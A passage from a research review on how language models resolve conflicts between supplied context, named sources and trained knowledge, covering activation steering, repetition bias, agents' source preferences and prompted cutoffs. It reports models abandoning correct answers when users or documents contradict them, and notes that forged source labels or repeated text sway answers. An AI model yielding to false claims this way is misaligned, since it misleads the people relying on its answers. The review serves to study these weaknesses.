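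They then compared the model's activations on prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the final token from one run into the other was enough to switch the answer. The answers appeared in later layers, so the model apparently selected a source before it retrieved the answer. Layer 24 seemed essential for both answers.

The researchers looked for a single direction, u, in the layer-16 vector that represented this choice. They replaced the vector's component along u with the corresponding component from the run with the opposite instruction. They then adjusted u until this swap produced the other run's answer as reliably as possible. With u fixed, they no longer needed a second run and could set the component by hand:

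new vector = old vector − (its component along u) + c × u

The researchers set c to 6 to make the model follow the context and to −6 to make it answer from memory. The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% this way without any written instruction, compared with 95% when it received the instruction. With the same direction, the ordinary instruct model, which had no training on the task, reached 73%, well above what it achieved with written instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

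This is the strongest evidence that a model can represent the choice between sources as a single number. The effect was less dependable when the model had to reason from the supplied text than when it could copy the answer. For example, if the text states that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2, the model has to use the false sum to reach 4. The direction also failed completely in the base model without examples, though with ten examples in the prompt it worked better than instructions did.

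### A vector built from 27 relations

Fine-tuning a model to obey instructions may create or strengthen the mechanism researchers then find. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, avoided this problem by computing a direction from ordinary activations. They collected facts from 27 relations, such as place of death and employer, and for each one had GPT-5 mini write two short sentences containing the same false answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, one sentence places the ridge in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds.

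The researchers averaged the activations for each type of sentence across 7,642 data points and subtracted one average from the other:

arbitration vector = average for irrelevant sentences − average for relevant sentences

Adding a positive multiple of this vector should make a model treat the false answer as irrelevant and rely on memory, while adding a negative multiple should make it copy the false answer. The experiments tested both predictions on questions from two datasets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, using Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B.

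When the prompt presented the false answer as an official record, the models almost never gave the trained answer. Adding 30 times the vector at the false answer's tokens raised the share of trained answers on PopQA to as much as 66% in Gemma2, 74% in T5Gemma and 25% in OLMo. In the opposite test, the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, for instance as an entry in some official logs. Subtracting three times the vector then made the models copy the false answer in up to 34% of cases in Gemma2, 46% in T5Gemma and 15% in OLMo.

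The paper nevertheless concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall, because copying required a smaller push and hardly affected the fluency of the output. The push for copying also worked when applied at the false answer, the subject or the last token. Recall required ten times the push, made the output less fluent and worked only at the false answer. There, the intervention cut the model's attention to the false answer, and attention then shifted to the subject. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the prompts differed.

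Yu and colleagues also found recall harder to induce than copying, but Jin and colleagues induced it at least as readily by removing attention heads. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the method. Researchers also disagree about where to intervene. Farahani and colleagues argue that the model has already accepted the context by the last token, yet Minder's group steered Llama toward either context or memory at that position. The two groups used different models and different ways of finding the steering direction, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

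The arbitration vector contrasts relevant sentences with irrelevant ones, so it may represent only whether a sentence answers the question, and not whether its source is reliable. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the context if it contained one and to use their own knowledge otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that this instruction may have influenced the mechanism they measured.

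### Conflicts in generated code

A question about a capital city usually has a one-word answer, but a change to a programming interface can affect many lines of code. In *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights first wrote Python code for a set of problems. The researchers then gave the models each problem again, with a notice that a function or operator in their code no longer existed. Some notices also named a replacement function that worked identically. The notices were invented, so they imitate an outdated interface but don't test whether the models know about real changes to Python.

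All three models mostly kept using functions that the notice had ruled out, although the two larger models followed the notice more often. Surprisingly, answers that followed the notice were less often correct when it named a replacement than when it only said the function was gone. The largest model often used both the old function and the new one.

Bae and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the first generated token to detect which source a model was relying on. The classifiers did well on the kind of task they were trained on. But when classifiers trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners were applied to code, their accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected by chance. It peaked at 80.65% in the 8B model, where layers 18 to 21 gave the best results. This is some evidence of a signal shared across tasks in the larger model, but 80.65% is the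 highest result from many layers and three models.

The researchers also steered the models by adding or subtracting a vector from their activations. To get this vector, they took the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a conflict and kept the part along the classifier's direction. Most answers did not change. When they used the classifier trained on questions to steer the 8B model on code, the model switched to its trained knowledge in 25% of the cases where it had not already used it, and to the notice in 9%. The highest rate on any code task was 41%, for switching the 3B model to its trained knowledge. The published averages imply that this rate comes from only about 17 prompts, because the model already relied on its trained knowledge in most of the others.

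### Obstacles to a reliable switch

These interventions work best on prompts similar to those used to design them. Yu's memory head failed outside geography, half of Gemma's top memory heads changed roles when a paragraph replaced a sentence, and the classifier trained on questions mostly failed on code. Rewording a question also had a large effect in *Memory vs. Context?*, so a setting that corrects the balance for one wording could easily overcorrect for another.

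JuICE and Minder's direction transferred better, so the failures do not prove a general switch is impossible. But even a perfect switch would only enforce a fixed rule unless something set it for each question, and a fixed rule has the defects described earlier. None of these experiments used sources with known error rates and tested whether an internal signal tracked those rates. Minder and colleagues leave for future work a model that decides automatically when to use its context.

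The largest model in the steering experiments has 13 billion weights. Customers who use a commercial model through an online service normally cannot alter its activations, so only its developer could apply these methods. The mechanism may also change with scale. The arbitration vector was much weaker in the 1B model than in the two 2B models, and the signal that Bae's group could transfer to code was clearest at 8B. We cannot tell from either trend what happens in a model many times larger.

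Deployed systems also work with long documents and several conflicting sources, while most of these tests used one short text. Farahani and colleagues did not test passages that a search engine had returned. Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, which gives them many opportunities to switch between memory and context. *Memory vs. Context?* included reasoning models, but when they generated answers it limited them to ten tokens, too few to work through a conflict first.

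## How models weigh named sources that disagree

When two documents disagree about someone the model has never encountered, it can't use what it learned in training to choose between them. If the documents are otherwise alike, their sources are the only reason to prefer one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built such conflicts in *Whose Facts Win?* and measured how much the name of a source changes a model's answer.

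### Invented facts from invented sources

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, each described by a table of attributes. They altered one value at a time to make 7,440 pairs of tables that were otherwise identical. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Because the entities are fictional, no model could have learned the answer in training. Without source names, the models chose the original and altered values about equally often.

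The sources were fictional too. A table might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, the Melvidra News Press, a private person called Matthew Chen or the social media account @GrantedMortal7505. An invented name conveys little more than the type of source, whereas the model might have responded to a real newspaper's name based on what it had learned about that newspaper. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

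Each model read both tables and had to answer a question with "A" or "B". Many models lean towards the first or the second table whatever it contains, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then compared the probability of an answer with and without source names:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Here, "preference" means only the shift in probability that source names cause. If a model gives A a probability of 50% without names and 65% when a registry supports A and an anonymous account supports B, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

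All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall favoured governments most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether private persons or social media users. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same under different instructions and answer labels.

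The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply responding to a large number. Academic titles, age, sex and a newspaper's closeness to the subject had only weak effects.

When no sources are named, the best answer to when Sarah Kim was born is that nobody can tell. When the researchers repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as an option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, and only one gave it more than 50%. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly reports that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

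### Repeated text and real corroboration

The researchers then gave the less trusted side more support. They set one table from a government source against a claim from social media, and varied how many accounts made the claim and how many times the claim's table appeared. The figures below are average shifts in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one account and one table.

| Sources for the claim | Claim appears in one table | Claim appears in two identical tables |
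|---|---|---|
| One social media account | 0 (baseline) | 30.0 |
| Two social media accounts | 6.2 | 33.9 |

In the odds formula, only the number of accounts could matter, because a copy adds no evidence. The models responded mostly to the number of tables. A second copy added about 30 points with one account and 28 with two, whereas a second account added only 6 points when the table appeared once and 4 when it appeared twice. (The published figures are averages of absolute differences, so these subtractions are approximate.)

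The 33.9-point shift for two agreeing sources comes mostly from repeated text rather than from the number of sources. The arrangement with two accounts named above a single table makes this clear, because most of the shift disappears when the text appears only once, even though there are still two sources. Nearly all of the shift remains when one account is repeated and there is no majority. Without these comparisons, the shift would have looked like the tendency to follow the majority that earlier studies had found.

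Repeating a table was enough to reverse how the models ranked sources. All the models favoured social media over the government when the social media table appeared twice, but favoured the government when a single table was attributed to two social media accounts. Even a table marked "No source available" usually beat one from a named source if the unsourced table appeared twice. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source did weaken the effect somewhat.

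When two anonymous accounts publish identical tables, one may have copied the other, so a model's small response to the second account is not necessarily a mistake. But its large response to a second copy from the same account is a mistake. People make a similar error, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to them if they have seen it before.

Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the error by instructing the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect more for a repeated source than for two different ones, so the models made some use of the distinction. But the instruction usually failed to restore the original order of sources, the only exception being the largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights.

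A model's answers about which sources are more credible do not reliably predict which ones it favours when they disagree. The researchers asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables, for 15 contrasts such as government against newspaper. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour and stronger. In 38 cases, the two were significantly opposed. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured tables from younger people over tables from older people, but chose the older person when asked who was more credible.

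All these models are old, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Two much newer models did near-perfect arithmetic in Shao and colleagues' copying experiment, which suggests that current models may handle repetition better, at least when the prompt makes the repetition obvious.

### Training a model to ignore copies

The researchers had more success with further training. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here the teacher was an unaltered Gemma-3-4B and the student was the same model with a small set of additional weights. The teacher saw each conflict without repetition. The student saw it both without repetition and with one table repeated, and training minimised

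loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term preserves the model's original preferences between sources. The second teaches it to answer as though the copy were not there. A final stage of 200 steps used only the first term.

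The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 entities, all between newspapers and private persons. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources that were absent from the training data, and also told it to consider each source's credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Conflict | Preference for government, nothing repeated | Shift when the other side is repeated |
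|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 before, 21.5 after | 45.9 before, 9.6 after |
| Government against social media | 3.4 before, 9.1 after | 33.2 before, 7.2 after |

Before training, the shift from repetition was larger than the preference for the government in both conflicts, but afterwards it was smaller. The shift fell by 79% in one conflict and 78% in the other. The training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The figures after training also include the effect of the instruction, so they don't show what the training achieved alone.

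A student trained this way can be no better than its teacher at choosing between sources. It may also learn to ignore too much. In the original models, two accounts sharing one table had a small effect. After training, the effect of two accounts in separate tables was closer to that. This is appropriate if one account copied the other, but independent accounts should count for more. The experiment doesn't test whether the student can tell these cases apart.

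Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing the duplicate tables beforehand would also have worked here. But they argue that copies are much harder to find in a real document collection, and that deleting them without considering their sources would be wrong.

### The user as a source

A claim can also come from the person asking the question. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Each prompt contained no claim about the answer, one claim attributed to either the user or a document, or one claim from each. The claims could be right or wrong, and paired claims appeared in both orders.

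A regression estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, the factor was 12.1 for the user and 18.4 for a document, so the user had 0.66 times the document's influence. This ratio was below 1, meaning the document had more influence, in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average ratio was 0.90, a mild preference for documents, but individual ratios ranged from 0.43 to 1.55.

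Training after pretraining shifted the models' preference towards documents. In the Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19, a preference for the user, to 0.85, a preference for documents. In the Qwen3 models, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that this training may favour authoritative sources, but they didn't test the explanation.

The attribution mattered much less when the claims sounded more natural. When GPT-4o wrote claims to fit each question, instead of the claims following a bare template, the average ratio rose to 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for mathematics. The preference may also depend on the set-up. Schuster and colleagues report that *LLMs trust humans more, that's a problem!* (2025) found that models favoured information from the user over an external knowledge base.

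Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable" because the models readily accepted correct claims but gave up their own correct answers too easily when a claim was wrong. In one set of results, the models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when the user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. They accepted corrections 87% of the time from the user and 90% from a document. Attributing a claim to a document instead of the user therefore raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers by 10 percentage points, but raised the rate at which they accepted corrections by only 3.

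In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B kept correct answers 45% of the time. Telling it in the prompt to rely only on its own knowledge raised this to 57% without making it less receptive to correct claims. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered the rate to 33%.

Fine-tuning on all the combinations of right and wrong claims had a larger effect. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answers 67% of the time after the training, up from 18%, but accepted corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. On an equal mix of cases where it should keep its answer and cases where it should accept a correction, its success rate rose from 55% to 66%.

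### Signs of credibility within the text

Models often receive documents without a source name and have to judge them by the text alone. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that answer "yes" or "no" to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They removed web addresses and publication dates, gave a model one paragraph from each side, and told it to answer using only those paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

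Relevance to the question was the best predictor of the win rate in every model except GPT-4. The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Starting the paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially.

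It is reasonable for models to give some weight to relevance, since a page about sweeteners in general is less informative about aspartame than a page specifically about it. But the added line contains no evidence, and any website owner can write it. It is harder to judge whether models should give references so little weight. A model had added these references, so they weren't a sign of real research, and a reader who suspected this would be right to ignore them.

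Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to the win rates, much like the stated preferences in *Whose Facts Win?*. The study tested Llama 2, GPT-4 and other models of that period, so it doesn't establish that current models share the weakness. Its results don't contradict those on named sources, because the models weren't shown the sources' names.

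### The sources that agents choose

An agent is a model that acts for the user, for example by searching for products or papers and choosing from the results, so its preferences between sources determine what the user sees. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on real newspapers, journals and shops. They gave a model two items with the same meaning, labelled them with different sources, and asked it to choose the better one.

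The models clearly preferred some sources to others. These preferences were stronger in larger models and similar in models from different companies. They also depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

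Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name, but 53% of the time when it appeared under its handle on the social network X. Some models treated a source differently depending on whether its age was given as the year it was established or as a number of years. Here too, models' stated preferences often did not match their choices, and the size of the mismatch varied widely between models and kinds of source.

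Khan and colleagues then used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents each story through a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Most of the larger models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices largely followed the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

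The researchers looked for a simple cause of these preferences by counting how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets, but the counts didn't explain them. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so the cause may still lie in what the texts said.

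In these tests, the competing items had the same content or at least covered the same event. Real search results differ in quality as well as origin. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scientific papers in response to 4,822 requests. A separate model, which did not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

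Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Agent chose the worse result (median) |
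|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The results may have differed in ways the requirements didn't cover, so the source's name may not explain the whole gap. To isolate its effect, Song and colleagues took pairs that met the same requirements and swapped their source labels. The same item did better under the favoured name in every model and area, though a few of the differences were not statistically significant. When Llama 4 Maverick chose products, the difference was 65 percentage points.

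The researchers also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented retailers such as Kelto and Varnis. Training always rewarded choosing the better product, but in one version the better product came from Kelto 80% of the time. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked the retailer favoured in training 70–75% of the time. The models showed no preference if each retailer had the better product equally often in training. The same balanced training almost eliminated an existing preference for Amazon over three competitors.

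The models had correctly learned that the retailer's name predicted quality in training. Their mistake was to keep using the name when the descriptions already showed that both products met the request. A name is most useful for judging what the description leaves out. In many of the real searches, for example, the user had set a price limit but the results gave no price, and agents justified their choice by saying that a favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the favoured shop's share of choices in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

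Telling the agents that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed that share by about one point at most, while telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points. In Khan and colleagues' study, models that ignored the request to be unbiased about news outlets readily followed an instruction to look for a low price among Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano then chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time instead of 48%. In both studies, it was easier to give a model a new reason for a choice than to make it disregard an old one. However, the researchers in Song's experiment had not checked whether the other shop was usually cheap, so a deployer who used that instruction would be replacing one unsupported assumption with another.

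### When both sources may be right

A preference between sources is useful only if one of them is wrong. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (September 2026) therefore divides the six types of conflict in its dataset, ContextConflict (5,781 examples), into two groups. In conflicts over misinformation, inference and time, the model has to find one correct answer. In the other three types, it should write a summary that represents every document fairly. For example, two documents may describe different people with the same name (ambiguity), give a diagnosis at different levels of detail (granularity), or present different views on a political question (perspective).

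Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 had the best accuracy on conflicts over time (68.0%) and misinformation (61.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on conflicts over inference, where one document contains a faulty step of reasoning, but its accuracy was only 44.3%. Knowing who wrote each document would help little with conflicts over inference, since the model has to find the error itself.

The misinformation tests included invented evidence written like a research paper, with citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 38.6% of these questions correctly, although the supplied documents supported 89.9% of the statements in its responses, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5. Checking that every statement has a source can't detect this kind of failure, because the false document counts as a source.

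The researchers estimated each document's contribution to a summary by calculating how much more probable the summary became when that document was present, averaged over all combinations of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of ambiguous cases, the first document accounted for 69% of the total contribution. To counteract this, the researchers recorded the model's activations for each document alone, averaged them, and shifted the model's activations towards that average while it generated text. They report more balanced summaries and higher accuracy on the questions with one answer.

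### Which preferences would be right

Schuster and colleagues decline to say which sources a model should trust. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that interest groups can capture an institution and that marginalized people may know more about their own situation than the authorities do. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which American readers found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, a case that a ranking with newspapers above individuals would get wrong.

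In the odds formula, a source's reliability always depends on the kind of question. These experiments mostly used facts such as dates of birth, on which a civil registry deserves more trust than an anonymous account. But the government that runs the registry may be a poor source on its own conduct, and the label "government" alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. When the models in Khan's experiment chose between journals, they came closer to what the formula requires, since they trusted a medical journal on medicine but not on computer vision.

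A model can rank sources correctly and still give them the wrong weights. Suppose the registry is right 95% of the time and the account 80%, and only two dates are possible. If they disagree, the registry's date has an 83% chance of being right (odds of 19:4), which corresponds to a source preference of 33 points. Gemma-3-4B's preference for government over social media was 3.4 points before training. These reliabilities are invented, and a strong habit of choosing by position can hide part of a preference, but 3.4 points still looks much too small. The 30-point preference for a repeated claim should have been zero.

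In all these experiments, only a few words in the prompt identified the source, so a forged label would have had the same influence as a genuine one. Follower counts can also be faked, because people can buy followers.

To test whether a model gives sources the right weight, researchers need sources whose accuracy they know. Schuster and colleagues' sources have no track record, and in Li and colleagues' prompts the user and the documents were right equally often. Guo and colleagues told the models how accurate a source was, so their experiment comes closer to such a test.

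## Why instructions to prefer new information are unreliable

Deployers who want a model to prefer new documents usually start by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Answer only from the passage below". This takes little effort and needs no access to the weights. It works some of the time, but two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how often.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested six models on questions with at least two documented answers. They first asked each model, in several wordings, which answer was correct, and kept only the questions on which it consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model one of three passages: one that supported its answer, a genuine one that supported the other answer, or an absurd one written by GPT-4o. For example, if a model answered that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos,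 a moon of Mars, the genuine passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to an alien dance party.

The six models were told to answer strictly from the passage and use no outside knowledge, but all were less accurate when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model, scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. The paper calls this the largest drop, but its results include a larger one, from 87.4% to 41.6% in Qwen2.5-14B.

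Jeripity Venkata found that the five newer models described earlier almost always obeyed the same kind of instruction. Each model saw one false sentence about each of 100 facts from PopQA, under two instructions. The first was to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and use no prior knowledge. The second was to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. Among answers that matched either the document or the trained answer, all matched the document under the first instruction, and 6% to 71% still did under the second.

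Those percentages leave out every reply that matched neither answer. The published rates are precise enough to reconstruct the counts for the 100 facts.

| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Gave the document's answer | Gave its trained answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
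| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The instruction stopped the first three models from repeating the false sentence. But Gemini gave its trained answer to fewer than half the questions, and the rest of its replies may include refusals, other wrong answers and names that the scoring program failed to match. A low context-following rate therefore doesn't mean a model gave its trained answer instead.

The two experiments differ in how much the models had to do. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that stated the answer, so a model could obey by copying it. Sun and colleagues also set a copying task, in which the model had to extract the sentence that answered the question, and contradictions hardly affected performance on it. On a measure of overlap with the correct sentence, Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 for passages that agreed with what it had learned and 81.2 for absurd ones. When the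 same model had to choose among four answers, including the one it remembered, it chose the passage's answer for only 41.6% of the absurd passages. The model could evidently find the claim in the passage but often didn't give it as its answer.

Sun's experiment also used stricter scoring. The prompt invited models to list every choice they considered correct, and a model that named both the passage's answer and its own got no credit. Plausibility probably also contributed, since a wrong film director is easier to accept than an alien dance party. Neither team tried its documents on the other's task, so their results don't show how much each difference matters.

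### Following a passage and ignoring one

Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that models are worse at ignoring a text than at following it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, this depended on how plausible the text was. The table shows how often five models gave the required answer when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training.

| Model | Told to follow, plausible passage | Told to ignore, plausible passage | Told to follow, absurd passage | Told to ignore, absurd passage |
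|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 18.4% | 38.2% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 48.5% | 42.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% | 25.7% | 41.6% | 48.4% |

Three of the five models were better at following plausible passages than at ignoring them, and one was about equally good at both. Four of the five were better at ignoring absurd passages than at following them. OLMo2-13B scored only 25.9% on following even when the passage agreed with its own answer, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the task itself. GPT-5.2 was also affected by plausibility. When told to ignore the passage, it gave its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage was absurd and 33.7% if it was plausible.

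The researchers also added an explanation to the passage of why the contradicting answer was right. Qwen2.5-14B then gave the passage's answer 85.5% of the time when told to follow the passage. When told to ignore it, the model gave its own answer only 4.1% of the time, far less often than random guessing would. The instruction to use memory had almost no effect when the passage included an explanation.

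These scores measure only whether a model followed its instructions. A model that disobeyed by giving the passage's answer may still have been correct, because the plausible passages were genuine and real sources supported both answers. Under the odds formula, a model that follows an instruction to ignore such a passage discards evidence.

The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. A deployer who already knows that a document is worthless can leave it out of the prompt. But the deployer can't remove what the model learned in training, so making the model follow a document that contradicts its memory means relying on the instruction or on a more invasive method.

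### Stronger wording and conditional rules

When an instruction fails, people often make it more forceful. Sun and colleagues tested three strengths of wording on two models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Compared with neutral wording, the strongest version raised Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks from 46.5 to 49.5 and lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Mistral's success at ignoring plausible passages rose from 15.3% to 23.1%, still far below its 55.1% when the passage agreed with the model.

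Sun and colleagues conclude that the wording changes the scores but not the pattern, but one of their results contradicts this. In the wording test, under the neutral instruction, Mistral followed plausible contradicting passages more accurately (57.5%) than agreeing ones (44.8%), the reverse of its result in the main experiment. For this model at least, how much a contradiction lowers accuracy depends on the prompt.

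Repeating the passage instead of the instruction made models more likely to follow the passage. When models were supposed to answer from memory, this repetition distracted them less than an explanation did. But it also distorted their answers when they had to report both sides of a disagreement. With one agreeing and one contradicting passage in the prompt, repeating the contradicting passage several times raised the share of errors in which models reported only its answer from 23.1% to 48.1%. Schuster and colleagues tried to correct this repetition bias with a prompt about credibility, mostly without success.

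Real deployments often need a conditional rule, such as "use the documents, but fall back on your own knowledge if they don't help". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three rules on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models: use only the context, use the context first, and use memory first. They tested each rule with documents that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. A model passed a question only if it gave the required answer in all nine combinations of rule and document type, and no model passed more than half the questions in any dataset.

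That result sounds worse than it is, because a model that was right 90% of the time in each of the nine combinations, with independent errors, would pass only 0.9⁹ = 39% of the questions. It is more worrying for deployers that the same change of instruction had opposite effects in the two model families. When the documents contradicted the models' memory, changing the rule to "use only the context" lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10.2 points and raised the Qwen models' by nearly 20. A prompt tuned on one family may therefore reduce accuracy in another.

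Instructions to set memory aside also fail when a model grades other models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare free-text answers with a reference answer and told it not to fact-check or rely on world knowledge. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In one example, the question was whether people can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice, which matched the reference answer of "yes". GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Companies that use a model to check whether answers follow their documents should expect some errors of this kind.

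### Instructions to forget

The problem is especially hard for researchers who test forecasting methods on past data, because the model must not use anything it learned about the outcome. DatedGPT trains a separate model for each year, which avoids the problem but produces weak models. The alternative that needs no additional training is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on an earlier date.

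*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompted cutoffs on three kinds of question. The first kind was about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president is when the cutoff is 2022. The second was about the definition of a word whose meaning has since changed. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third was about the consequences of a later event that the question did not mention. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, and one that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic.

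Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of direct questions, 70.0% of definitions and 19.2% of consequences. The test for definitions was easy to pass, because the new definition only had to move closer to the old meaning. The table adds two models that reason in writing before they answer, and gives success rates for one of the two prompts.

| Model | Direct questions | Definitions | Consequences |
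|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

The reasoning models did much better on consequences, presumably because they could work out what else would have to be different. But asking an ordinary model to reason did not have the same effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and GPT-4o's success on consequences fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brought up events from after the cutoff. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, going from 61.6% to 61.2%. (The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because Asai and colleagues kept only the questions about consequences that every model answered correctly without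 a cutoff.)

Asai and colleagues got better results when they asked the model to begin its answer by briefly stating its own cutoff. GPT-4o's success on consequences rose to 64.6%, and to 66.4% when they added a sentence of relevant facts with their dates. This may be because the restatement puts the rule directly before the answer, where the model is more likely to use it.

They also tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. They set a cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time on average, and the version with both restatements succeeded 89.5% of the time. The correct answer was always "No", so a model that denied every historical event would have scored 100%. The instruction may therefore also have suppressed facts from before the cutoff, which a forecaster needs,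 and this test would not have detected it.

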